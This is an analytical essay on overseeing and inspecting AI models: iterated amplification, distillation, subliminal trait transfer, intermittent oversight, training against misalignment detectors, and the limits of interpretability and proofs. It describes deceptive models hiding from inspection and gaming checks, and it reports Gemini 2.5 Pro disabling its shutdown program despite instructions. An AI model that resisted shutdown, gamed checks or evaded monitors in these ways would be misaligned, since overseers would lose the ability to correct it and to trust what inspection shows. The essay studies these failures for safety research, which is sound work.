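Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed *iterated amplification* for tasks that people can neither demonstrate nor judge well, such as designing a transit system. A person, H, works with several copies of the current model, M. Call the combination Amp(M). Each cycle has four steps:

1. H receives a question, breaks it into easier ones and gives these to copies of M.
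2. H combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
3. Training adjusts M to give the same answer directly, without H or the easier questions.
4. The improved M becomes H's new assistant.

Suppose the question is where a card ends up after 64 identical shuffles. H can ask one copy of M where the card is after 32 shuffles, and another where a card in that position goes after 32 more. Once M can track a card through 32 shuffles, Amp(M) can track one through 64, and M can learn to do the same. At the start, M answers at random and H has to work alone, so M first learns to answer the questions that H can answer unaided.

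Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, including one about repeated shuffles. M learned almost as fast this way as it did from correct answers, although each question took about twice the computation. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to break a question down, instead of tens of millions of correct answers. But H was a hand-written program, so the experiments don't show whether people can break down real problems in this way.

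H and M together form an *amplified overseer*, who can judge more than H could alone. H sees every step of the work this overseer does as teacher, but nobody sees the steps taken by the student, the trained model. Christiano and colleagues expect the student to use a different procedure from H's, and they want it to be free to do so, because solving the pieces separately can be very inefficient. Trust in H's method therefore doesn't automatically extend to M's.

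### What a student can lose

Suppose the teacher is a sound version of the toy classifier, which answers "boat" whenever h = 1. A student trained on its answers to the original photographs can still learn the flawed score 0.2h + 0.8w, because it gives the same answers on those photographs. The developer could correct this by having the teacher label some photographs of boats on trailers, but someone would first have to think of that case.

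Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that developers routinely overlook such differences because they assume that a student whose main score is close to its teacher's has kept the teacher's other qualities, such as refusing when it should or answering with appropriate confidence. Models with similar scores can also give different answers. A teacher and a student that each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right can disagree on up to 20% of them. In the experiments of *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), which mostly used students of the same design as their teachers, agreement was always below 100%. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) also cites earlier work in which accurate students did not necessarily agree with their teachers.

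The differences can be large on inputs chosen to expose them. Wang cites a study of models that work with computer code, in which researchers changed inputs in ways that should not have affected the models' behaviour. Up to 62% of the behaviour they compared differed between teacher and student, which ordinary accuracy had not revealed. Under adversarial attack, the students' performance fell by up to 285% more than the teachers'. These are the worst cases reported, for one kind of model. Wang wants developers to publish what a student has kept and lost, and why they accept the losses. That would be useful, but it can cover only the qualities that someone decided to measure.

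### Traits that pass through clean data

A student can also learn traits that nobody meant to teach it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed everything else from its output. A student trained on the numbers also came to prefer owls, an effect the researchers called *subliminal learning*. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), the same procedure can transfer misalignment and unsafe behaviour.

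A model with two weights, p and q, shows how this is possible. Let p + q determine which numbers it outputs, and let q alone determine its preference for owls. The original model has p = q = 0, and the teacher has p = 0 and q = 1. The student starts from the original weights and is trained only to match the teacher's numbers, which requires p + q = 1. The gradient is the same for p and q, so the student ends at p = q = 0.5. It has half the teacher's preference for owls, although the data contained only numbers.

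In a differently built model, the numbers might depend on p − q, and matching them would make q negative. The effect seems to need the teacher and student to share an origin. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that it does not appear when they come from different base models, and that filtering the data by meaning is not enough to stop harmful traits. In iterated amplification, each student could easily start from the same weights as the model inside its teacher, which is the risky case.

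Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced the transfer to a single direction in the activations. They measured the average shift in the teacher's activations when it was instructed to love an animal. When they removed the direction of that shift while the teacher wrote its numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference. Without that removal, training on the numbers moved the student's activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the preference. An inspector who has the base model could therefore look for such a shift, but would still have to work out what the direction means.

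The effect may be much less general than it first appeared. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it when they trained a small add-on to the weights, a common way to save compute, but not when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of traits when all the weights were trained. Both groups worked with small open models. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect in OpenAI's models as well, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its service trains them.

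The more worrying result for an inspector is that the trait depended strongly on the instructions at the start of the conversation. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using an opening line that told the student it was ChatGPT. When tested with the same opening line, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers to questions such as which animal it liked best. The figure was 13.0% with no opening line and 0.9% with Qwen's usual one, so an inspector who tested the student only with the usual line would have missed its preference for wolves. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes a way to find traits passed to a student without knowing in advance what they are.

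Distillation might also remove a flaw. Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* considers a capable model that may have learned bad aims because its training rewarded cheating. Developers often can't avoid such training when they first build the model, but they can then filter the cheating out of its outputs before training a fresh student on them. Redwood calls such techniques mildly to moderately promising. They could fail because some bad outputs are too subtle to filter out, because the good outputs reveal enough about the teacher for the student to reconstruct its aims, or because any training that produces so capable a model tends to produce the same aims. A developer can't tell from the outputs alone which of these has happened.

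### Can an inspector check that the mechanisms match?

If the teacher is itself a network that inspectors have already studied, they might try to show that the student works in the same way. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, describe a test for this that doesn't require anyone to explain the mechanism. For two networks, A and B, it works as follows:

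1. Find the circuit that each network uses for a task.
2. Make variants of A by altering parts outside its circuit, and do the same for B. The variants should still use the original mechanism.
3. Measure how well a simple linear conversion turns one network's activations into another's.
4. Count how often a variant of A is closer to A than B is, and how often a variant of B is closer to B than A is.

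If A and B use the same mechanism, the variants should be closer only about half the time, and the score is near 1. If the variants are always closer, the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 versions of each. Comparisons between different sorting methods scored 0.43 on average, and comparisons between sorting and counting scored 0.01. They then tested language models on a task that requires working out which of two people received something. Comparisons within the GPT-2 family scored 0.73, those within the Pythia family scored 0.92, and those between the two families scored 0.13. This matches earlier research that found one circuit in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models.

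The test has a serious gap as a way to sign off on a student, because it treats everything outside the circuit as irrelevant, and a hidden flaw may well be there. A search for the toy classifier's circuit would leave out the sticker detector, and the test would then alter it freely. The test also compares the activations of two networks, whereas Amp(M) is a person consulting several copies of a model. And since Christiano and colleagues expect a good student to find its own procedure, a low score wouldn't show that anything is wrong. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) tries to avoid this last problem by training the student to reproduce the teacher's circuits as well as its outputs, but this works only for circuits that somebody has already found.

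### Why the training data might be enough

Christiano argued in 2018 that inspectors may not have to find every rare input on which a model fails. He distinguished two kinds of failure. In a *benign failure*, the model handles an unfamiliar situation badly, as when the toy classifier sees a trailer. In a *malign failure*, it remains competent but works towards an unintended goal. Benign failures can be disastrous too, but he thinks ruling them all out is neither necessary nor possible. He hopes for a worst-case guarantee against malign ones.

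He argues that a malign failure takes intelligence, because the model has to pursue the wrong goal skilfully, and that training makes a part of the model intelligent only if that part affects performance on the training data. The parts that would carry out a malign failure must therefore already do something on the training data, and inspectors can study them there. He gives feature visualisation as an example of a tool for this, citing Olah and colleagues (2017) and Simonyan and colleagues (2013).

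He illustrates this with aliens who train people to solve mathematical problems. The people always solve them, so the aliens learn nothing from testing their behaviour. If the aliens could read their thoughts, they might find that the people cooperate only because they expect to be killed otherwise, and would stop as soon as they saw a way out. The aliens could learn this without knowing what the way out would be.

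The argument makes the inspector's job easier, but the job is still hard because the argument applies only to the skill behind a malign failure, not to whatever triggers it. A trigger as simple as the sticker detector could redirect a capable planner to another goal, and it might stay inactive on all the training data. An inspector would have to notice, as the aliens did, that the planner's good behaviour depends on a condition. For a distilled model, the relevant training data also include the data used to train its starting weights. A student that starts from a large language model already has many skills that training on its teacher's answers may never exercise.

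When the argument appeared online, a commenter objected that transparency adds safety without giving a guarantee, because nobody can be sure that the tools show every possible failure in a form people understand. The commenter also thought the argument assumed that the model would not work well outside its training data. Christiano replied that he made no such assumption and claimed only that the intelligent parts must do something on the training data, because training selects only for good performance there. His reply answers the second objection but not the first, because parts that are active on the training data may still be unreadable, as much of a model's activity is with current tools.

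### An inspection at every step

Christiano also thought that understanding a model's reasoning probably requires being much smarter than the model, and hoped that amplification would provide such an overseer. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned this into a procedure he calls imitative amplification with *intermittent oversight*. M learns to imitate Amp(M) as before. Whenever the target of imitation changes, a person assisted by the previous version of M inspects the new one, using transparency tools and inputs designed to make it fail. If the inspection finds deception or another potentially catastrophic problem, the developers stop and either fix it or look for another method.

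Hubinger suggests that inspectors could check for a simpler property that rules out deception, such as *myopia*, instead of looking for deception itself. A myopic model chooses each answer by a fixed standard, such as how close it is to what the teacher would say, while a non-myopic model chooses answers for their consequences. For example, if an overseer asks whether a certain safety test is worth running, a myopic student gives the answer that the teacher would give, but a non-myopic student that would fail the test might say no so that nobody runs it. Deception of this kind depends on caring about what happens after the answer, so a truly myopic model would have no reason for it.

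Myopia might be easier to recognise than deception, because the inspector would look for one way of choosing answers rather than for every possible deceptive plan. But nobody has shown that current tools can do this. The inspector would have to establish why a model gives its answers, and the output of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested rarely included such causes. Myopia also wouldn't protect against a deceptive teacher, because a student that only tries to match its teacher will match the deceptive answers too.

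### Can the overseer stay ahead?

Hubinger argues that the overseer has the advantage because it is always at least as strong as anything the student has learned to imitate. But he notes that the student may become stronger than its targets by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and that it must do this to some extent or the method would be too expensive to compete. He also notes that hiding deception may be easier than finding it, in which case even a stronger overseer would fail to catch it. Which side has the advantage depends largely on the tools available for inspection.

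The inspections must also come early, because a deceptive model may start to disguise its deception. Hubinger therefore wants them frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears. This assumes that deception is clumsy at first and stays clumsy at least until the next inspection. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, an earlier essay by Hubinger, describes the harder case of a model that behaves well only because it hasn't yet worked out that deceiving people would serve its aims. Inspectors would find no deception in such a model before release, but it might reach that conclusion afterwards, given more time to think.

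The same essay also considers how the overseer could fail. The overseer relies on M, so a flaw in M can weaken the inspection that should detect it. If one corrupted student passes and becomes the overseer's assistant, it may hide the same flaw in its successors. Hubinger calls this the *recursion problem*. It can happen without any plotting by the model. For example, if M fails to recognise certain sabotage in code, a person who relies on M to read code will probably miss it too, and the next student may inherit the blind spot.

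Hubinger proposes using an older version of M, one that the developers still trust, to inspect newer ones. If it finds a problem, it can search the saved versions for the point where the problem began, and training can restart from just before then. Each inspection halves the range, so about ten are enough to search 1,000 saved versions, provided that the flaw persists once it has appeared and the inspections are reliable. An older version is safer but weaker, and it may be worse at interpreting a newer model the more training separates the two.

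### What a pass is worth

How much a developer learns from a passed inspection depends on the share of students that are flawed, the check's sensitivity and its false-alarm rate. Suppose 10% of students are flawed and the check wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 students, 900 are sound and 855 of those pass. If the check has a sensitivity of 60%, it catches 60 of the 100 flawed students and passes the other 40. So 40 of the 895 students that pass, or about 4.5%, are flawed. The table gives the result for other sensitivities. Its last column assumes that ten students in a row pass, as they might in iterated amplification, and that their flaws are independent.

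| Sensitivity | Flawed students that pass, out of 1,000 trained | Share of passing students that are flawed | Chance that at least one of ten passing students is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 100 | 10% | 65% |
| 10% | 90 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 | 0.12% | 1.2% |

A check with a sensitivity of 10% misses 90% of flaws, so a pass is almost worthless as a basis for approval, even if every flaw the check does find is real. With a sensitivity of 60%, a pass roughly halves the risk. *calibrating alignment evals* similarly argues that a published pass rate of 97% means something very different if the evaluation's sensitivity is 60% rather than 99%.

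More false alarms also make a pass less informative. If the check with 60% sensitivity wrongly flagged half of the sound students, only 450 sound students would pass, and 40 of the 490 passing students, or 8.2%, would be flawed. A check that almost no model passes is also impractical. Hubinger acknowledges that his method would take too many resources to be competitive if training didn't naturally produce models transparent enough to pass.

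Nobody knows the right numbers for a real student. Success rates in auditing games give some idea of how sensitive inspection is to planted flaws, but it could be far less sensitive to a student that has inherited its overseer's blind spots. The last column is optimistic for the same reason. If a flawed student helps to inspect the next one, later inspections will probably be less sensitive than the first.

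### Training against the check

If an inspection can tell good students from bad ones, developers could build it into training and penalise the student whenever it fails. Hubinger's 2020 overview also includes this variant, in which the student learns both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) assigns to it.

In the toy classifier, suppose the check flags any unit that responds to water and has a weight above 0.5. The score 0.2h + 0.8w fails. Training could remove the penalty by changing the score to 0.6h + 0.4w, which classifies boats on trailers correctly. It could also keep the old score by splitting the water detector into two identical units, each with a weight of 0.4. Both versions pass the check and fit all the photographs equally well, so this training does not favour the sound version, 0.6h + 0.4w.

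If training often takes the second route, the check loses sensitivity without any visible sign, and all the students might pass and look better than before. For example, sensitivity might be 60% when measured on ordinary students but only 10% for students trained to pass. Then 9.5% of the students that pass would be flawed, instead of 4.5%.

The essay *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* uses a more pessimistic example, in which nine out of ten attempts produce a misaligned model and the test correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. A developer who uses the test only after training, and discards every model that fails, will finish with an aligned model half the time. If the developer instead trains models to pass the test, and the test is easy to get around, the chance of finishing with an aligned model may stay at 10%. The 50% figure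 follows from the assumptions, but the essay acknowledges that the 10% figure is a judgement about what training would do.

Others consider the contrast too sharp. One commenter pointed out that discarding models also changes which ones survive, so the comparison should rest on how each use of the test affects the number of aligned models and the chance that a misaligned one passes. A longer reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that some measures are better used in training and others held back for testing. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* allows that training against a misalignment detector could be useful, and more useful the more robust the detector is. Hubinger doubts that an inspection after training would catch a model that is actively trying to fool the tools, so he thinks it is probably necessary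 to prevent deception during training.

These positions are partly compatible. A developer could train against one tool and keep another for the final decision, but this works only if the two tools tend to miss different flaws, which is hard to establish. Researchers could test this by training AuditBench models against one tool and measuring how much worse the others become at finding any remaining misbehaviour. Until someone measures this, a developer who has trained against a check shouldn't also count a pass on it as evidence for approval.

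### After a failed check

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger reports that Olah sees the main benefit of inspection as a "mulligan", or second try. If developers find that a model has learned something dangerous, they throw it away and start again. Olah expects this to help with ordinary faults, as long as the model isn't trying to deceive the tools. He also sees promise in using inspection to give a model feedback during training, but warns that the model may learn only to look right. Distillation makes second tries cheaper, because a developer who already has the teacher can often train another student for much less than the teacher cost.

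Christiano is more cautious. He accepts that developers could use a failure they understand to create new training examples, but only if they have great faith in their tools. After many rounds of this training, they might have removed only the failures they could understand. He advises developers with any doubts to treat a potential catastrophe found by inspection as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

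The earlier numbers support him if flaws come from the method rather than from chance. With 60% sensitivity, 60 flawed and 45 sound students out of 1,000 fail, so 57% of the failures are real. If each new student is an independent draw, the developer can discard the failure and try again, and a student that then passes is flawed with a probability of 4.5%, as before. But suppose that 10% of training methods always produce flawed students and the rest never do. The developer's first student fails, and a second one trained in the same way passes. The probability that this second student is flawed is

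(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 36%

The developer has the same clean result in both cases, but the risk is eight times as high in the second. Real flaws probably fall somewhere in between. Before accepting a second student, the developer would have to find what made the first one fail and change it. If nobody can identify a cause, the first failure is still evidence against the second student.

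## What stronger tools are needed, and could any of them give a guarantee?

To approve a model, a developer needs a tool that covers all of it, including any parts that stay inactive during the inspection, and that still works if the model has learned to look good. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), Hubinger lists eight levels of progress towards such a tool. The term "tech tree" comes from strategy games, in which players need some inventions before they can get others.

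Hubinger distinguishes three ways to get a model that people can understand. Developers can inspect it after training, reward it during training for being easy to understand, or choose a design that is easier to read. The tree mostly leaves design aside, because he doesn't expect it to be enough by itself.

The levels depend on what an inspector has to show. *Best-case transparency* lets the inspector pick a part of the model and explain it, while *worst-case transparency* requires establishing whether something exists anywhere in the model. In the toy classifier, explaining the water detector requires only best-case transparency, but ruling out a sticker detector requires worst-case transparency. A tool is *robust to training* if its readings stay accurate even when developers train a model to produce good readings.

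| Level | What the tools can do | Nearest results so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explain most of the important parts of a trained model | Curve detectors, sparse autoencoders, attribution graphs |
| 2 | Explain why training produced those parts | A few individual cases |
| 3 | Explain parts correctly even after training on the explanations | Early experiments |
| 4 | Establish whether something exists anywhere in a model that isn't deceptive | Proofs about tiny networks; partial success in auditing games |
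| 5 | Explain why training produced it | None |
| 6 | Reliably train such things in or out, if the model isn't deceptive | None |
| 7 | Detect deception in a model that tries to hide it | None |
| 8 | Train deception away and know that it has gone | None |

### Where current tools stand

Most inspection tools belong on level 1, which is still incomplete. Attribution graphs, for example, still don't give satisfactory explanations for most prompts. Hubinger thought scale was the only obstacle to completing this level and expected that researchers would have to automate much of the work.

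For level 2, he cites Olsson and colleagues, who found that transformers suddenly learn during training to continue repeated sequences, so that after reading "A B" they follow the next "A" with "B". Anthropic also took a step towards level 2 when it found that mistranslated training examples probably caused Claude Opus 4.6's replies in Russian, but this explains one fault, not most of what training did.

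In 2022 Hubinger considered progress on level 3 essentially nonexistent. The toy classifier that passed a check by splitting its water detector shows why this level is hard. Hubinger suggested rewarding a small model for scoring highly on a measurement that normally indicates copying, then checking whether the model only copies or scores well in some other way. Researchers have since used activations to influence training, for example by removing the directions for an unwanted concept while the model learns. According to Google DeepMind, strong enough training pressure breaks all such methods. Its researchers are most hopeful about nudging a model towards one of two solutions when the other isn't much easier to learn.

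Auditing games test for level 4, because an investigator has to search the whole model for an unknown flaw. The best tool in AuditBench failed in many runs, and it worked by prompting the model, not by reading activations. Even a perfect level 4 tool would work only on models that aren't deceptive, and an inspector couldn't use it to find out whether a model is deceptive.

Hubinger thinks that at level 6, developers could train a model so that it never acquires something deception requires, such as planning far ahead. If the tool reliably keeps that property out from the start, developers never have to inspect a deceptive model. The myopia checks in his proposal for intermittent oversight follow the same idea. The approach works only if deception really requires the property. Hubinger notes that a model that plans only a short way ahead might still cooperate with later versions of itself,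 and so behave like one that plans further.

Hubinger expects level 7 to be harder than level 6 because a deceptive model might reason about how to avoid detection, while gradient descent, the process that adjusts the weights, takes small steps that developers may be able to follow. Without knowing how its activations work, the model could adopt a simple policy of behaving well until something very unusual happens, and rarely think about deception before then. Hubinger admits that gradient descent has advantages too, since it can change the weights directly and uses far more compute than the model does when it runs. No experiment has settled which is harder to deal with, so the order of the upper levels is his judgement.

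### Proving how well a network performs

A proof is the strongest candidate for a guarantee because it covers every input in its scope, including inputs nobody has tried. Gross and colleagues (2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest of several numbers. With four numbers from a vocabulary of 64, there are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. A computer can run the network on all of them and get its exact accuracy without anyone understanding how the network works. A language model has far too many possible inputs to test exhaustively.

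Understanding the mechanism can make the proof much shorter. These transformers have a single attention layer, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. In a simplified version, each number from 0 to 63 has a fixed weight, and the network adds up the weights of identical numbers and answers with the number that has the largest total. If each number weighs at least four times as much as the one below it, the network is always right. A smaller number can appear at most three times, so its total is at most three quarters of the largest number's weight. The proof therefore needs only 63 comparisons between the weights of neighbouring numbers.

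Now suppose that 31 weighs only 2.5 times as much as 30, while the other ratios stay at four or more. Three 30s together outweigh one 31, so the network gets the input 31, 30, 30, 30 wrong in each of its four possible orders. It gets every other input right, so its accuracy is about 99.99998%. But the short proof compares only neighbours, so it shows that some inputs with 31 as the largest number could fail, but not which ones. It has to count all 125,055 such inputs as possible failures, and therefore guarantees an accuracy of only about 99.25%.

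The short proof gives a looser bound because it groups many inputs together and applies the worst case to the whole group. A longer proof could recover the exact figure by also using the second-largest number and how often it appears. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on transformers trained from 151 random starting points and found the same trade-off. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and proofs that described the mechanism more accurately gave tighter bounds.

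This also makes proofs a good test of an explanation. Labels can score well even when they describe features of random networks, but an explanation that gets the mechanism wrong is unlikely to yield a proof that is both short and tight. Researchers can use this test on small networks even if they never prove anything about a large one.

### Why the proofs don't scale

A trained network's weights never match a tidy explanation exactly, and the remainder usually looks like noise. Much of it cancels out in practice, but a proof can't rely on that. Suppose an explanation leaves out ten terms, each of which adds or subtracts 0.1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.3, but a proof has to allow for a total of 1. The problem grows with each layer. If each layer can at most double an error, the bound on an initial error of 0.01 rises to about 10 after ten layers, which is too loose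 to be useful. Gross and colleagues identified these compounding errors as a key obstacle to such proofs.

Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the approach to networks with one hidden layer. The networks had learned a task from algebra, such as working out the result of two successive reorderings of five objects. The proof ran three times as fast as checking every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Earlier explanations of such networks had seemed plausible but gave no useful bound, and trying to turn them into a proof exposed what they had missed. However, this task has only 14,400 possible inputs, and a threefold speedup would make no practical difference for a language model.

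A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network is supposed to do. That is easy to write for a task like finding the largest of four numbers, but nobody has a formal definition of a harmful answer that covers every possible text. A bound on accuracy is an average-case guarantee, so if a proof shows that a model behaves well on 99.25% of inputs, the remaining 0.75% could include every input that triggers a hidden flaw. An alignment check would need a bound that covers every input, or one that limits the harm on the inputs it can't cover.

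In theory, a network can also have hidden behaviours that no efficient inspection can find, even with full access to the weights. This result assumes that certain mathematical problems have no fast solution, as most cryptographers believe. It also assumes that someone deliberately plants the behaviour in a suitable kind of network by rigging the random choices made in training, so it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour. But because no efficient method can work on every possible network, anyone who claims a guarantee has to say which networks it covers.

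### Estimates weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Christiano, hopes to avoid the problem of compounding errors by giving up certainty. Its researchers want to estimate how a network behaves by assuming that two things are unrelated until someone finds a connection between them.

Suppose a model does harm only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds for one in 1,000 inputs. From this alone, a proof can show only that the harmful rate is between zero and one in 1,000. If we assume the conditions are independent, the estimate is one in a million. An inspector who later discovers that the same cue triggers both would raise the estimate to as much as one in 1,000. With the same assumption of independence, an estimate could put the total of the ten leftover terms at about 0.3 instead of 1. By the 3/n rule, random tests would need about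 three million clean results to bound the rate at one in a million.

Such an estimate isn't a guarantee, and it can be badly wrong if the inspector misses a connection. A deceptive model is a dangerous case because its harmful steps would be connected on purpose. ARC's approach therefore depends on finding the connections that matter. Its researchers have conjectured that when a network has a property that would be extremely unlikely in a random network, a short explanation for that property exists. Nobody has proved this in general, and finding the explanation could still take a lot of computation.

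Hubinger placed this work on level 4 of his tree before ARC had published it. In an early test, Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024), both at ARC, estimated the probabilities of outputs that small transformers produce so rarely that ordinary sampling would almost never find them. One group of methods searched for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrected the estimate for favouring those inputs. Another modelled the network's activations and extrapolated from them, which is closer to ARC's long-term aim. Both beat ordinary sampling, but the search methods did better.

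### Models built to be readable

Developers could also train models that are easier to understand from the start. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained *weight-sparse transformers*, in which they forced most of the weights to be zero. Each unit then has only a few connections, so there is much less to trace. (A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, leaves the model's own weights unchanged.)

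One of their models had learned to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers removed parts of the model until only the circuit needed for this task remained. One early unit detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention step then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text, where the model predicts the matching mark. For several simple tasks like this, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

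Sparse models took roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability. Making a sparse model larger improved the trade-off between ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and leading language models have vastly more. The small circuits also explain only the tasks that someone chose to study. The researchers have begun to explore using sparse models to explain ordinary ones, but this has the same problem as other substitute networks, which can be inaccurate on unusual inputs.

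*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) argues for making a model readable only at certain points. Under *generative interpretability*, a model must produce several intermediate values that people can understand without extra tools, and its later steps must depend on them. In Yang's example, a model that handles a customer's refund request produces the refund amount as one such value. A person or program can check and change the amount before the model acts, and the change is bound to carry through to the later steps.

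Yang doesn't demand a fully readable model, for two reasons. First, requiring every unit or direction to carry a single clear meaning would rule out superposition, so the model could represent far fewer concepts. Leaving the computation between the readable values opaque avoids that loss. Second, Yang thinks multiple checkpoints are sufficient for audit, because they let someone trace a bad result to the step that produced it.

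The proposal includes no experiments, and the existing models of this kind are small and specialised. Yang acknowledges that nobody knows how to build a set of readable concepts as broad as a language model's knowledge, and cites the Cyc project, which began assembling such a set by hand in the 1980s, as evidence that manual construction is intractable. Readable checkpoints also wouldn't rule out a hidden flaw. An auditor could confirm that a refund amount is correct without learning why the model chose it, and the opaque computation between two checkpoints could still respond to a rare trigger.

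A more modest approach is to avoid making models less readable. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that before Anthropic uses a significant algorithm change in training, it now assesses how the change affects monitoring. Commercial pressure may discourage this approach. Google DeepMind's researchers think models will probably shift from reasoning in words to reasoning in lists of numbers, because such lists can carry much more information. Developers could then no longer read the reasoning directly and would need a way to translate it.

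### Are ordinary networks more readable than they seemed?

Building readable models would be less urgent if ordinary ones turned out to be easy to read. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that much of the evidence for units that respond to unrelated things had been misread. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the example of a unit that responds to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects pointy things, since it also responds to cats' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

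With the help of AI tools, he examined 500 random units in GPT-2 XL, an older language model with 307,200 of them, and judged that about 70% had one main meaning. In 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of the model's units. Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes a preliminary estimate for a newer model, Qwen3-32B. Cammarata separated each unit's positive and negative activations and found one main job in about 90% of cases. Mowshowitz considers the work important but warns that the 1.7% and 90% aren't comparable, and he thinks some of the excitement went too far.

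If the result holds up, it would bring level 1 of Hubinger's tree much closer. But the result also depends on how broad the labels are. "Pointy things" covers foxes and cars, but people can use it to predict what activates the unit only if they can say in advance which objects count as pointy. Researchers could test this by having people who haven't seen the unit's activations predict its response to new pictures.

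Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete account of what a unit does, because a unit for pointed objects might do something quite different in combination with a unit for socks. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of units, and nobody can check every combination. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah's warning that a large part of what networks contain may be like dark matter, which researchers can't observe.

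### How much understanding should researchers aim for?

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the most ambitious target, which was for Anthropic to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal many kinds of problem, from a tendency to deceive to weaknesses that let users bypass safeguards. He bet strongly that such a tool would exist within five to ten years, but worried that very powerful AI might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore wanted companies, universities and governments to speed up the research.

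His optimism rested on recent progress with features, circuits and an auditing game, but he acknowledged that much was missing. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, while he thought even a small one might contain a billion concepts or more, so perhaps 3% were known. He also compared the use of these tools to medicine, where a doctor scans a patient, treats the disease and scans again. If developers treat a model by training it until the scan looks good, the second scan is informative only if the tool is robust to training, which means it must reach at least level 3 of Hubinger's tree.

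Meeting the target would not give a guarantee, because a tool that finds most problems can still miss the worst one. The target also seems far off, given how often the white-box tools in AuditBench missed flaws that researchers had planted.

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Tools give incomplete and partly inaccurate descriptions of a model, so an inspector who finds no deception can't tell whether there is none or the tool missed it. The problem gets worse if a future model represents deception in an unfamiliar way. Nanda recommended combining several imperfect methods that fail in different ways, rather than switching to behavioural tests, which a capable model could also fool.

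Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda now thinks his most ambitious vision for the field is probably dead. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes him as saying that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding enough of a model's messy details to give robust guarantees. This is his judgement of what researchers can achieve, and he hasn't proved that such guarantees are impossible. His view fits well with the record of compact proofs, which small unexplained remainders were enough to spoil.

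Nanda's team had already moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. They now start from a safety problem, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first. Their work on sparse autoencoders was part of the reason for the change. They had spent months improving how accurately and sparsely autoencoders copied activations, without finding out whether this made the tools more useful. Tests on practical tasks answered that question much faster.

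Answering a question about a model may take little inspection, as one of their cases shows. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish. It sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, it always complied. They ended the investigation there, without using any white-box tools.

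The companion post from Google DeepMind describes the new aim as "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration". Investigators start from one suspicious action and collect evidence about whether the model was scheming or confused. This approach suits tools that give useful hints but are incomplete and imprecise. But it leaves level 4 and above unsolved, because evidence about one action can't show that a model contains no harmful behaviour elsewhere.

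Some critics think this gives up too much. A commenter on the team's article objected that nobody can predict the practical use of a great discovery, citing Newton and Darwin. Others replied that most progress comes from many modest improvements, and that these can reduce the risk a lot without solving alignment. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more specifically that the pragmatic approach compares white-box research with black-box methods that don't have its extra overhead. As a result, it argues, the work that survives is whatever wins that comparison, whether or not it improves understanding.

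Nanda and colleagues accept that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though their team disagrees about how many. They think too many already do, because such work is more appealing. They also accept complex methods, provided that these beat simple ones on an important task. That condition is reasonable for a method that is ready to use, but it disadvantages research like compact proofs, which may take years to compete with prompting on any practical task and could still be the only way to support a worst-case claim.

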